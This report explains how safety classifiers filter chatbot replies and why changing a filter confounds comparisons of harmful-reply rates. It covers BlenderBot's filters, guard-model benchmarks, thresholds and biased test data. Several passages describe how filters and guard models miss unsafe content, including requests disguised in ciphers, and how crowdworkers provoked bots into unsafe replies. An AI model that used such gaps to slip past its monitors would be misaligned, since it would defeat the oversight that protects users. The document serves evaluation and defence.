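# Safety classifiers as chatbot filters, and how upgrading one changes comparisons of inappropriate-response rates

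## What is compared when a chatbot answers through a safety filter

A safety filter checks a chatbot's replies before the user reads them. Many chatbots combine a language model, which writes the replies, with a classifier, a second and often much smaller model that blocks the replies it scores as unsafe. A count of the inappropriate replies that reach users therefore measures the language model and the classifier together.

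Developers and researchers publish rates of inappropriate replies as evidence that a new version of a chatbot behaves better than the old one. If the developer also replaced the safety filter between the two measurements, the rate can fall even if the model writes exactly what it wrote before.

### The path of one reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get back at a neighbour. The model drafts a reply, and the filter gives the draft a score that rises with the harm the filter detects. The user sees the draft unchanged unless its score exceeds a set threshold, in which case the filter blocks it and the user sees a prepared message that declines to answer or suggests another subject. The user may see no sign that this message replaced a draft.

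*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety classifier in BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, as a second line of defence on top of the model. When the classifier judged a draft unsafe, the chatbot gave a canned response instead. Some other systems screen the user's message before the model writes anything, and some hand a blocked draft to another model for rewriting. Here, "filter" without qualification means the classifier that screens the drafted reply.

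In this report, "raw model" means the model that writes the replies, with no filter applied. "Filtered system" means the model, its filter and the replacement replies together, which is what users interact with.

### The rates

Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are inappropriate. The filter catches 12, so 8 reach users, and the rate of inappropriate replies falls from 2.0% to 0.8%. Filters also block acceptable drafts by mistake, and this one blocks 49 of the 980.

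| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Share of drafted replies that are inappropriate before filtering | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Catch rate | Share of inappropriate drafts that the filter blocks | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Miss rate | Share of inappropriate drafts that the filter lets through | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of acceptable drafts that the filter wrongly blocks | 49 of 980 (5%) |
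| Visible rate | Share of replies shown to users that are inappropriate | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |

The visible rate here counts replacement replies as replies, because users sent 1,000 messages and received 1,000 answers, 61 of which were prepared replacements. Leaving out the replacements reduces the denominator to 939 and gives a rate of 0.85%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of false alarms. A filter that blocks many acceptable drafts shrinks the second denominator and raises that rate, even though users see the same number of inappropriate replies.

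All of these rates depend on which drafts the judge labels inappropriate. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that labels replies when results are measured. The filter also labels replies, but it does so to determine what the user sees, and its labels are checked against the judge's to determine whether it was right.

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, collected replies from two OpenAI models to 1,250 prompts that trained annotators had written to touch on sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Human judges found 46 of the replies harmful, a raw rate of 3.68%. Microsoft's production filter would still have let 30 of the 46 reach the user, a visible rate of 2.40% of all replies, or 2.65% of the replies that passed. The 120 replies it blocked comprised 16 of the 46 harmful ones (a catch rate of about 35%) and 104 of the 1,204 acceptable ones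 (a false-alarm rate of about 8.6%).

Published figures with similar names can measure different quantities. Hu and colleagues also report an end-to-end "false positive rate" of 2.08% for the same setup, which is the number of harmless *prompts* that ended in a block divided by all 1,250 turns. This figure is useful for knowing how often customers ask a harmless question and get no useful answer, but it is not the filter's false-alarm rate.

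### Two changes and one difference

Now let the developer release a new version of the chatbot from the running example. The visible rate was 0.8% and is now 0.4%, so that 4 inappropriate replies in 1,000 reach users where 8 did before. Several histories fit these two numbers:

- The model has not changed and still drafts 20 inappropriate replies, but a new filter catches 16 of them.
- The filter has not changed and still catches 60%, but a new model drafts only 10 inappropriate replies, of which the filter catches 6.
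- The new model is worse and drafts 40 inappropriate replies, but a much stronger filter catches 36.

In the last case, the visible rate halves as it does in the other two, even though the model has become twice as likely to write something inappropriate. A reader who sees only the two visible rates can't tell which of the three cases occurred. If both the model and the filter changed between the measurements, the difference reflects their combined effect, and separating their contributions requires a further measurement. Xu and colleagues noted in passing that a filter upgrade affected the baseline in their own comparison, the older system against which they compared the new one.

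Counts of blocked messages have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. A filter with fewer false alarms would produce such a drop, but so would a more lenient filter or a change in what users ask for. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust, which would rule out leniency, but a count of blocks cannot confirm that claim. When a cybersecurity or biology request to Fable is blocked, the user gets an answer from an older Claude model instead of a prepared message. The filtered system then contains more than one model that writes replies, and its visible rate depends on all of them.

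### Three claims that sound alike

"The new chatbot is safer" can mean that the model is safer, that the filter is better, or that the whole system is safer. People switch between these meanings, though each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim that the new model is safer than the old one is about raw rates. Supporting it requires giving both models the same prompts with the filters off and judging their drafts. Visible rates can support the claim only if both models ran behind the same filter. Even then, the comparison calls for some caution, because the filter may catch a larger share of one model's bad drafts than of the other's.

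A tester can check whether a new filter is better by running the old and new filters over one fixed set of drafts and comparing their catch rates and false-alarm rates. Both rates are needed because a filter that blocked every draft would have a perfect catch rate and a visible rate of inappropriate responses of zero, but would make the chatbot useless. Hu and colleagues measured this loss of useful replies directly. With no filter, 94.0% of turns in their test ended in a harmless and relevant reply, compared with 85.7% with the reply filter on.

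Visible rates support the claim that the whole system is safer, provided that the prompts and the judging match. Users have most reason to care about this claim, and they benefit when a company halves its visible rate, even if only the filter improved. It is a mistake, though, to credit the model with that improvement, and perhaps then release it without the filter.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that have identical model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in their safeguards. Results from testing one product through its safeguards therefore do not apply to the other.

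In tests reported in the same document, which model looked safer depended on whether the operator's standing instructions were present. On single harmful requests without those instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. On Anthropic's consumer site, where standing instructions precede the conversation, Fable 5.1 had the higher rate, at 99.53% compared with 98.54% for Opus 5. The tests added written instructions rather than a filter, and Anthropic ran them without its extra production safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to filters.

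Evaluators outside the company often cannot remove the filter, so they must decide how to count its blocks. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models carry out hazardous actions in settings from chat to robot control, counts an answer blocked by the provider's filter as a refusal. In its single-turn settings, a filter blocked the first answer of Claude Fable 5.2 in 32 episodes, 27 of them in a task where the plan would have mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid. The rule is reasonable, since nobody received the plan, but the resulting scores measure the model and filter together. A reader who takes them as a measure of the model's own caution credits the model with the filter's blocks.

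### What counts as inappropriate

The count of 20 inappropriate drafts in the running example depends on the drafts themselves, the written standard used to judge them, and whoever applied it.

Hu and colleagues used a four-level scale (safe, low, medium, high) and called a reply harmful if any category reached medium. If they had set the threshold at low, the raw rate for the same drafts would have been the same or higher. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. For example, many of the replies about illegal drugs that counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. Another company with a looser standard could report a lower rate for the same replies, so comparing the two rates would not show which chatbot is safer.

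People also disagree about the same reply. Users of BlenderBot 3 could mark a reply as inappropriate, and Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers assess each of the 2,272 replies marked this way in their data. By majority vote, the crowdworkers rated 45.8% of them as good, meaning that they found no fault of any kind. Some users may have flagged replies mischievously, and others may have had a different idea of what is appropriate, so the figure does not show that users were wrong almost half the time. Xu and colleagues take the high disagreement across their feedback categories as a sign of how hard conversational replies are to assess. A rate based on user flags is therefore not interchangeable with one based on crowdworkers' ratings, even for the same chatbot in the same month.

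### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. They wrote about red teaming, in which testers attack a system with prompts meant to draw out undesirable behaviour and report the share of attacks that succeed, but they extend the argument to other evaluations of generative AI. They start from the statistical distinction between an estimate, which is the number a test produces, and an estimand, which is the underlying quantity that the number estimates and that people want to compare.

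Chouldechova and colleagues call their first condition conceptual coherence, which requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer. A similar mismatch occurred in one AI study they examined, where a new attack method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a prompt succeeded, while the old method had only one response per prompt. A prompt that succeeds on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the scores did not establish that the new method was stronger.

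Whether the inappropriate-response rates of two filtered chatbots are comparable depends on the claim. Comparing the visible rate of an old system with its old filter to that of a new system with its new filter shows what users of each system see, but not which model writes fewer inappropriate replies, because the filter has removed a different share from each. Comparing one chatbot's raw rate with another's visible rate supports no claim about models or systems. The prompts also have to match. Hu and colleagues found that 2.65% of the replies that passed the filter were harmful on their deliberately difficult prompts, but only about 0.08% in a replay of ordinary production traffic, where an automatic judge assigned the labels.

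The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each number must measure the quantity it stands for. The choice of prompts can make a measurement invalid. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of "harmful" prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a chatbot can answer without breaking any reasonable policy.

The judge can also make a comparison invalid, even when the same judge labels both systems. In one worked example, two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of error on each. A filter upgrade could plausibly have a similar effect because it changes which replies are left to judge. It removes the blatant cases but leaves the subtle ones, and prepared messages make up more of the sample.

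Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems of either kind are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in fine detail. For a filtered chatbot, the most important data to log are the model's drafts. If the operator kept only what users saw, the drafts that the old filter blocked are lost, and the old model's raw rate of inappropriate responses can't be calculated.

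## Screening replies with a learned safety classifier

The drafts a filter removes depend on its classifier's training examples, how much of the conversation the classifier receives, and the threshold the developer sets. A developer can adjust any of these without changing the model that writes the replies.

### From labelled examples to a blocked reply

Developers build a filter by collecting messages that people have labelled safe or unsafe and training a language model to predict the labels. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained their classifiers on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, 8,000 offensive examples from a dialogue dataset, and 16,000 examples that crowdworkers had written to fool an existing classifier. Their smaller classifier had 256 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the chatbot it screened.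 Another classifier, more than twice the size of the smaller one, was only slightly better.

The classifier can receive the draft alone or the draft together with the messages before it. In one test conversation, a user mentioned going to the park to take people's belongings when they weren't looking, and the chatbot answered that this sounded like a lot of fun. That reply is harmless on its own. Giving the classifier the earlier messages raised its F1 score on provoked conversations from 78.3 to 80.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, which is the share of flagged items that are unsafe (2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)). It is high only when both are high.

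The classifier outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the threshold by trial. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect sensitive topics such as politics and medical advice. They tried several thresholds on conversations about those topics and on small talk, looking for one that caught enough of the sensitive conversations without flagging too much of the small talk. They settled on 0.55 for most topics and 0.7 for sexual content and dating.

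When a draft's score exceeds the threshold, the system can show a replacement reply, ask the model for a new draft, or move on to another candidate the model has already written. A new draft may also be inappropriate and may get past the filter. It looks like any other reply, so an outside evaluator cannot count the blocked drafts.

When a chatbot displays its reply word by word, its filter has to score unfinished text, and the user may have read the beginning of a reply before the filter cuts it off. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, worked on a related problem in models that accept images as well as text. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to predict, during generation, whether the reply would turn out harmful. They were addressing a flaw in filters that check only the user's message, which block every risky-looking request, including those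 the model would have refused or answered with a warning.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Return to the chatbot that drafts 20 inappropriate replies and 980 acceptable ones. The developer keeps the model and the classifier as they are and tries four thresholds, with these invented but typical results:

| Threshold | Inappropriate drafts blocked | Acceptable drafts blocked | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Visible rate |
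|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 60% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 40% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 16 of 20 | 147 of 980 | 20% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 19 of 20 | 392 of 980 | 5% | 40% | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 halves the visible rate but blocks 98 more acceptable replies, or about 25 for each additional inappropriate one. Lowering it again to 0.1 blocks another 245 acceptable replies to catch three more inappropriate ones, or about 82 each. This ratio rises because the worst drafts tend to have the highest scores, so the additional drafts blocked at a lower threshold are nearly all harmless.

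A better classifier separates safe from unsafe replies more accurately and can reduce both missed unsafe replies and false alarms. If a developer announces that a new filter halved the rate of inappropriate replies that users see, the classifier may be better, or the developer may only have lowered the threshold for blocking a reply. Readers need the false-alarm rate to tell which.

### Provoking a chatbot to train its filter

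BlenderBot 3's filter comes from the two-stage design that Xu and colleagues described in 2020, in which a classifier screens the replies that another model writes. Earlier chatbots already had a separate classifier, which Xu and colleagues called a classic safeguard. Their contribution was to train it on conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and to measure how much that helped.

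In their design, the classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the chatbot gives a fixed, non-committal answer or changes the subject to one of 1,087 topics that the researchers considered safe. For example, when a user boasted of making fun of old people, the chatbot invited them to talk about the singer Gary Numan. The system adds the replacement reply to the conversation history so that the model can respond sensibly if the user takes up the new subject.

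Earlier researchers had asked people to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss. The resulting classifier was harder to fool, but it was trained only on human writing, and a chatbot's filter has to classify what chatbots write. Xu and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to chat with a bot for 14 turns and try to goad it into saying something unsafe. The crowdworkers marked each reply safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed what share of the population would object. Three other people then checked the labels.

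Many crowdworkers began by swearing at the bot, which helped little because existing classifiers already caught obvious profanity. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics, the crowdworkers' messages became less offensive and the bots' replies became more offensive. Crowdworkers also improved with practice, both from one task to the next and within a single conversation, apparently because they learned their bot's weak points.

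The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones.

### Safety and engagingness with and without the filter

To test the filters, Xu and colleagues set aside 180 of these conversations and had every version of the chatbot write the next reply to each. Three people judged whether each reply was safe. In a separate test, crowdworkers chatted normally with the bots. Other people then compared pairs of those conversations and were asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The underlying chatbot was the first BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters.

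| Version of the chatbot | Replies rated safe when provoked | Changes of subject in ordinary chat | Share preferring it to the unfiltered chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | none | n/a |
| Filter from earlier research | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| New filter, without the adversarial conversations | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| New filter, trained on the adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
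| The same, plus the topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |
| Topic classifier alone | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Safe replies trained in, no filter | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |

The first six versions use the same raw model. Replacing the older filter with the one trained on adversarial conversations cut the share of unsafe replies from 21.8% to 5.6%.

The new filter caught more when users provoked the bot, and it also interrupted ordinary chat less often, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies compared with 4.9% for the older filter. Some of those interruptions may have been justified, so not all of them were necessarily false alarms. But a lower threshold alone would not have reduced interruptions, so the new filter is also better at distinguishing unsafe content from safe content.

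Of the filtered versions, only the one with the topic classifier alone was significantly less popular than the unfiltered chatbot. The topic classifier interrupted about three times as often as the safety classifier, which Xu and colleagues thought might explain the result. They could not explain why adding a safety classifier seemed to restore the chatbot's popularity.

The 94.4% figure probably overstates how well the best filter works, because the filter was trained on conversations gathered in the same way as the test conversations, sometimes with the same bots. The test is also small, so the 2.2 percentage points that the topic classifier added amount to about four replies. Even simple questions can make the filtered chatbot fail. When asked for its least favourite country, it named the United States and said it hated living there.

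### Training safe replies into the model

The last row of the table shows the alternative that Xu and colleagues called "baked-in" safety. A classifier checks the training data before the model learns from it. Wherever the classifier flags the last message or the reply to it as unsafe, the developer replaces the reply with a change of subject. The finished chatbot then runs without a filter.

This raised the share of safe replies from 55.0% to 75.6%. When the same classifier was used as a filter, the share was 87.2%. Training a model to be safe also involves a trade-off between caution and usefulness. With fewer substituted examples, the model changed the subject in 29.3% of replies to messages from the forum site Reddit, and an automatic classifier flagged 3.3% of its replies. With more substituted examples, the flagged share fell to 0.9%, but the model changed the subject in 66.1% of replies.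 In the milder conversations of another dataset, it almost never changed the subject at either setting. Changing this balance requires retraining the model, whereas an operator can adjust a filter's threshold quickly.

A filter needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an openly released model can run it without the filter. Training the chatbot itself to be safe avoids both problems. It also makes results easier to interpret, because without a filter the rate of inappropriate responses is the same in the model's raw output as in what users see. According to Xu and colleagues, the main advantage of a filter is that any improved classifier can be combined with an existing chatbot.

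### The BlenderBot 3 filter

Meta's researchers trained BlenderBot 2 to give safe replies, but went back to a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3 because their evaluations indicated that it was safer and kept the chatbot engaging (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

They put several checks around the model:

- A classifier scored the reply in the context of the conversation. Its training data were the Wikipedia comments, the messages written to fool a classifier, and the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations.
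- A keyword list flagged words that might be inappropriate.
- Separate checks looked for subjects such as self-harm and covid, for which the developers had prepared specific messages.
- The classifier and the keyword list also screened the user's message.

If the classifier or the keyword list flagged either side of the conversation, the chatbot changed the subject. Meta's researchers later retrained the classifier.

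Screening users' messages made sense, since crowdworkers who reviewed them rated 31% as bad and called 42% of those rude or inappropriate. But the model might have handled many of those messages well, a drawback Li and Zhan describe. Screening also leaves a gap in the evidence, because when a user's message sets off the filter, the model may never write a draft that could be logged and judged.

When Shuster and colleagues turned the filter off, at least one of three automatic detectors flagged 1.1% of the largest model's replies to safe messages and 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to provoke it. On the public website, with the filter on, users flagged about 15 of 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. The difference between these rates doesn't measure the filter's effect, because the messages were different and an offended user may close the page without flagging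 anything. Shuster and colleagues also published conversations in which inappropriate replies got past the filter.

### Guard models in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer have to train a classifier from scratch, because several companies publish guard models, which are language models further trained to label messages and replies as safe or unsafe. Well-known ones include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text it classifies, so an operator can change the standard by editing the policy.

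In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models. They collected 5,000 replies from two safety-trained models and from altered versions of them that no longer refused harmful requests. Three large language models labelled each reply by majority vote. People reviewed the label when no model in the majority could support it with an exact quotation. By this standard, 45% of the replies were unsafe.

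| Guard model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | 0.6 / 8 | 81.7 / 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | 0.5 / 8 | 68.7 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6 / 4 / 8 | 81.5 / 83.1 / 83.6 |
| Octopus | Alibaba | 14 | 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 | 81.4 |
| NemotronGuard | NVIDIA | 8 | 80.8 |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 7 | 69.9 |
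| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1 / 8 | 51.0 / 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Meta | 8 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 / 9 | 50.4 / 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 1 | Meta | 7 | 34.7 |

A filter that blocked every reply would have a catch rate of 100% and a precision of 45% on this test, for an F1 of about 62. Four of the guard models scored lower, and Llama Guard 2 and 4 scored barely higher. F1 also doesn't distinguish between wrongly blocking safe material and letting unsafe material through. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked large amounts of safe material, while Llama Guard 4, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard erred mainly by letting unsafe material through.

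The larger YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance on replies, with a miss rate of 10.6% and a false-alarm rate of 14.8%. If those rates held for the chatbot with 20 inappropriate drafts in 1,000, the filter would catch about 18 of them and wrongly block about 145 acceptable replies, or about eight false alarms per correct block. The false-alarm rate in everyday use would probably be lower, because many of the safe replies in TRACE answer harmful requests and so resemble unsafe ones. Even so, a filter that is well balanced on TRACE, where nearly half the replies are unsafe, can block more acceptable replies than unsafe ones when unsafe replies are rare.

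All the guard models did badly when users disguised their requests in a cipher or another encoding. The best F1 on replies to such requests was 42.3, and the larger YuFeng-XGuard fell to 35.2.

Upgrading to a newer guard model may make a filter worse. Llama Guard 4 scored below the smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on TRACE, and *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard model, reports the same order on all six of its tests of users' messages.

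Another test reports misses and false alarms side by side. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives these averages over several benchmarks:

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| General-purpose language models (average) | 18.2% | 32.9% |

ShieldGemma rarely raised a false alarm here and missed half of the unsafe items, the reverse of its behaviour on TRACE. The two tests used different material, and they may also have used different thresholds or given ShieldGemma different descriptions of what to look for. How cautious or lenient a guard model is can change from one test to another, so an operator can't look it up as a fixed property.

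Developers' own comparisons show similar variation. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 93.5 on one benchmark and 64.1 on another, S-Eval. TRACE takes its harmful prompts from S-Eval, and several of S-Eval's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, so YuFeng-XGuard may have had some advantage on TRACE, where it came first.

*Semalith v1.4* (2026) compares its own small classifier, Semalith, with Granite Guardian 3.3. It reports that Granite Guardian did better on three benchmarks of plainly harmful material but wrongly flagged 54.9% of 532 benign items. Semalith flagged 47.4% of the same items. Since two unrelated classifiers each flagged about half of the set, the items may be unusually hard or their labels may be open to dispute.

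Two guard models can also have nearly equal F1 scores but flag very different shares of the same items. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' guard model, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Their scores for detecting harm were within a point of each other, but on one set of items Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8%, less than half the share that Qwen3Guard flagged.

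## Upgrading the classifier and checking that it is better

A developer can replace a filter with another company's guard model or retrain it on the mistakes it made in use. Meta's researchers retrained the BlenderBot 3 filter when they built the chatbot's successor, BlenderBot 3x. An upgrade of that kind has six steps:

1. Collect conversations from the running chatbot, especially those in which something went wrong.
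2. Ask people to label the messages safe or unsafe.
3. Retrain the classifier on the new labels together with the old training data.
4. Choose a threshold on labelled examples that were not in the training data.
5. Test the old and new filters on further examples that played no part in the training or the choice of threshold.
6. Release the new filter, and record its version, threshold and start date.

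The source of the training labels matters a good deal. Xu and colleagues trained a related classifier, which rates replies good or bad, on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from BlenderBot 3's users, and separately on about 23,000 labels from crowdworkers. It was right 80.7% of the time after training on the users' reactions and 88.8% after training on the smaller set from crowdworkers. The test labels also came from crowdworkers, which favoured the second version.

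A threshold chosen on few examples can shift because of chance differences in a few items. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is harmful. They treated a verdict as reliable if Jev's confidence was at least 0.93, the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of such verdicts were correct on 100 labelled items. When a new version of Jev came out, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two items. They kept 0.93 because it still met the 95% requirement. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents and showed that the new version passed almost as many harmful replies with high confidence as the old one (29 of 267, compared with 30).

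### Stricter or better

A new filter that catches more is not necessarily a better classifier, because lowering the threshold also raises the catch rate. The new filter may be stricter even if the developer keeps the threshold at 0.5, because a retrained classifier gives the same drafts different scores and may put far more of them above the threshold.

Two filters' misses are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. In the earlier table of thresholds, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the filter's catches from 12 to 16 of 20 inappropriate drafts and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. A new filter that also catches 16 and has a 15% false-alarm rate does no better than the old one did at 0.3. But if the new filter still catches 16 after the developer raises its threshold to bring false alarms down to 5%, the classifier itself has improved.

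Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, adjusted several filters for users' requests so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests. At that setting, the best single filter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of 344 harmful requests that the chatbot model was willing to answer. Flagging a request if either of two filters flagged it reduced the misses to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was lowered to give the same false-alarm rate. So 37 of the 45 extra catches came from accepting more false alarms, and only 8 came from combining two filters.

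Some developers now publish catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model for finance, health care and law caught 86.2% of unsafe prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Another common measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it averages performance over all false-alarm rates, including ones no operator would accept. On the subtlest version of Karne's harmful requests, the guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 54% of the requests at a 1% false-alarm rate.

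F1 has the opposite limitation. It describes a filter at one threshold, so a change in F1 could come from the classifier or the threshold. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) therefore reports both measures. In its tests on a hate-speech dataset, 72.3% of the posts that the classifier Laya flagged were hateful, but Laya caught only 6.1% of all the hateful posts.

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that the model had the same F1 as its predecessor on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals, but a lower false-alarm rate. If F1 stays level on the same test items while false alarms fall, the filter must also be catching fewer unsafe items. On this test, the newer model was therefore more lenient and, by F1, no better overall.

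Matching the false-alarm rates requires a labelled set separate from the test data. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's test of its own security filter, instead adjusts the filter's threshold on the test data to match each competitor's published false-alarm rate. The paper acknowledges that this slightly overstates the filter's F1, because the threshold is fitted to chance features of those items.

### The BlenderBot 3x filter on five test sets

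Xu and colleagues tested the old and new BlenderBot filters on labelled messages from the chatbot's users and on four public datasets. They reported F1 on the unsafe class, so correctly passed safe messages don't affect the score. The last two columns convert each score into the number of errors (misses plus false alarms) per 100 unsafe messages caught, which is 200 ÷ F1 − 200, with F1 as a fraction.

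| Test set | Old F1 | New F1 | Old errors per 100 caught | New errors per 100 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with BlenderBot 3's users | 51.42 | 98.44 | 189.0 | 3.2 |
| Crowdworkers provoking a bot (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 80.48 | 80.49 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.96 | 84.36 | 38.2 | 37.1 |
| Offensive messages written freely (Build-It Break-It Fix-It, standard) | 93.64 | 93.84 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
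| Offensive messages written to fool a classifier (Build-It Break-It Fix-It, adversarial) | 86.21 | 78.71 | 32.0 | 54.1 |

One reason to prefer F1 on the unsafe class, the one a filter has to find, is that an average over both classes can hide poor performance on it when most of the data is safe. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a simple classifier on Wikipedia comments, about nine in ten of which were safe. Its average F1, weighted by class size, was 94.8, but its F1 on the offensive class was only 71.4.

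Scores in different rows are not comparable, because F1 depends on how common unsafe messages are. A filter that catches 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones has an F1 of about 71 if one message in ten is unsafe, and about 38 if one in fifty is. Each row compares the two filters on the same messages, but Xu and colleagues don't report either filter's catch rate, false-alarm rate or threshold, so the new filter may be stricter, better or both.

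Xu and colleagues describe the two filters' performance on the public datasets as similar. This is true of three datasets, but on the adversarial messages F1 fell by 7.5 points and the number of errors per offensive message caught rose by more than two thirds. The offensive adversarial messages, which Dinan and colleagues collected, contain little profanity and depend more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. The test portion has 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the new filter would miss about 23 more offensive messages than the old one and wrongly flag about 23 more safe ones.

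Xu and colleagues do not explain the drop. Both filters had trained on other messages from the same dataset, so unfamiliar material is an unlikely cause. Perhaps training on the users' conversations shifted the classifier towards cruder kinds of abuse. Dinan and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 83.3 to 78.0 F1 on Wikipedia comments, when they retrained their own classifier on three rounds of adversarial messages.

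An operator can catch such losses by running every new version on old test items. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model that keeps learning from new attacks, uses 954 earlier prompts to check whether the updated model still recognises familiar kinds of harm.

The 98.44 on users' conversations also looks high, given how often people disagree about such messages. When Xu and colleagues tested the related classifier that rates replies good or bad, they kept only the messages on which all three annotators agreed. If they did the same for the filter, the test left out the borderline cases.

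### Test data that the old filter has screened

Xu and colleagues point out the larger problem that the old filter was running while people talked to BlenderBot 3, so any unsafe reply in their conversations was one the filter had missed. Such data over-represent the old filter's mistakes and leave out the unsafe replies it caught.

In an extreme case, Dinan and colleagues kept only offensive messages that their original classifier marked safe, so its F1 on the first round of these messages was 0.0 by construction. A classifier retrained on 1,000 ordinary offensive messages scored 51.7 on the same round. The same retraining raised F1 from 68.1 to 83.3 on messages collected without a classifier screening them, and lowered it from 83.3 to 80.6 on Wikipedia comments. The measured effect of the upgrade therefore ranged from a gain of 52 points to a loss of 3, depending on how the test messages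 were chosen.

In an invented example, a chatbot's model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 200 are inappropriate. The new filter catches more of those 200 than the old one does, and both have the same false-alarm rate.

| | All 10,000 drafts | Only the 9,390 drafts that the old filter passed |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate drafts | 200 | 80 |
| Caught by the old filter | 120 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| Caught by the new filter | 160 (80%) | 50 (62.5%) |
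| Acceptable drafts | 9,800 | 9,310 |
| Wrongly blocked by the old filter | 490 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Wrongly blocked by the new filter | 490 (5%) | 240 (2.6%) |

The true catch rate rises by 20 percentage points, but it appears to rise by 62.5 in the screened data. The old filter also appears to have no false alarms in those data, because users never saw the drafts it wrongly blocked. The new filter misses 10 inappropriate drafts that the old one caught, and none of them appear in the screened data.

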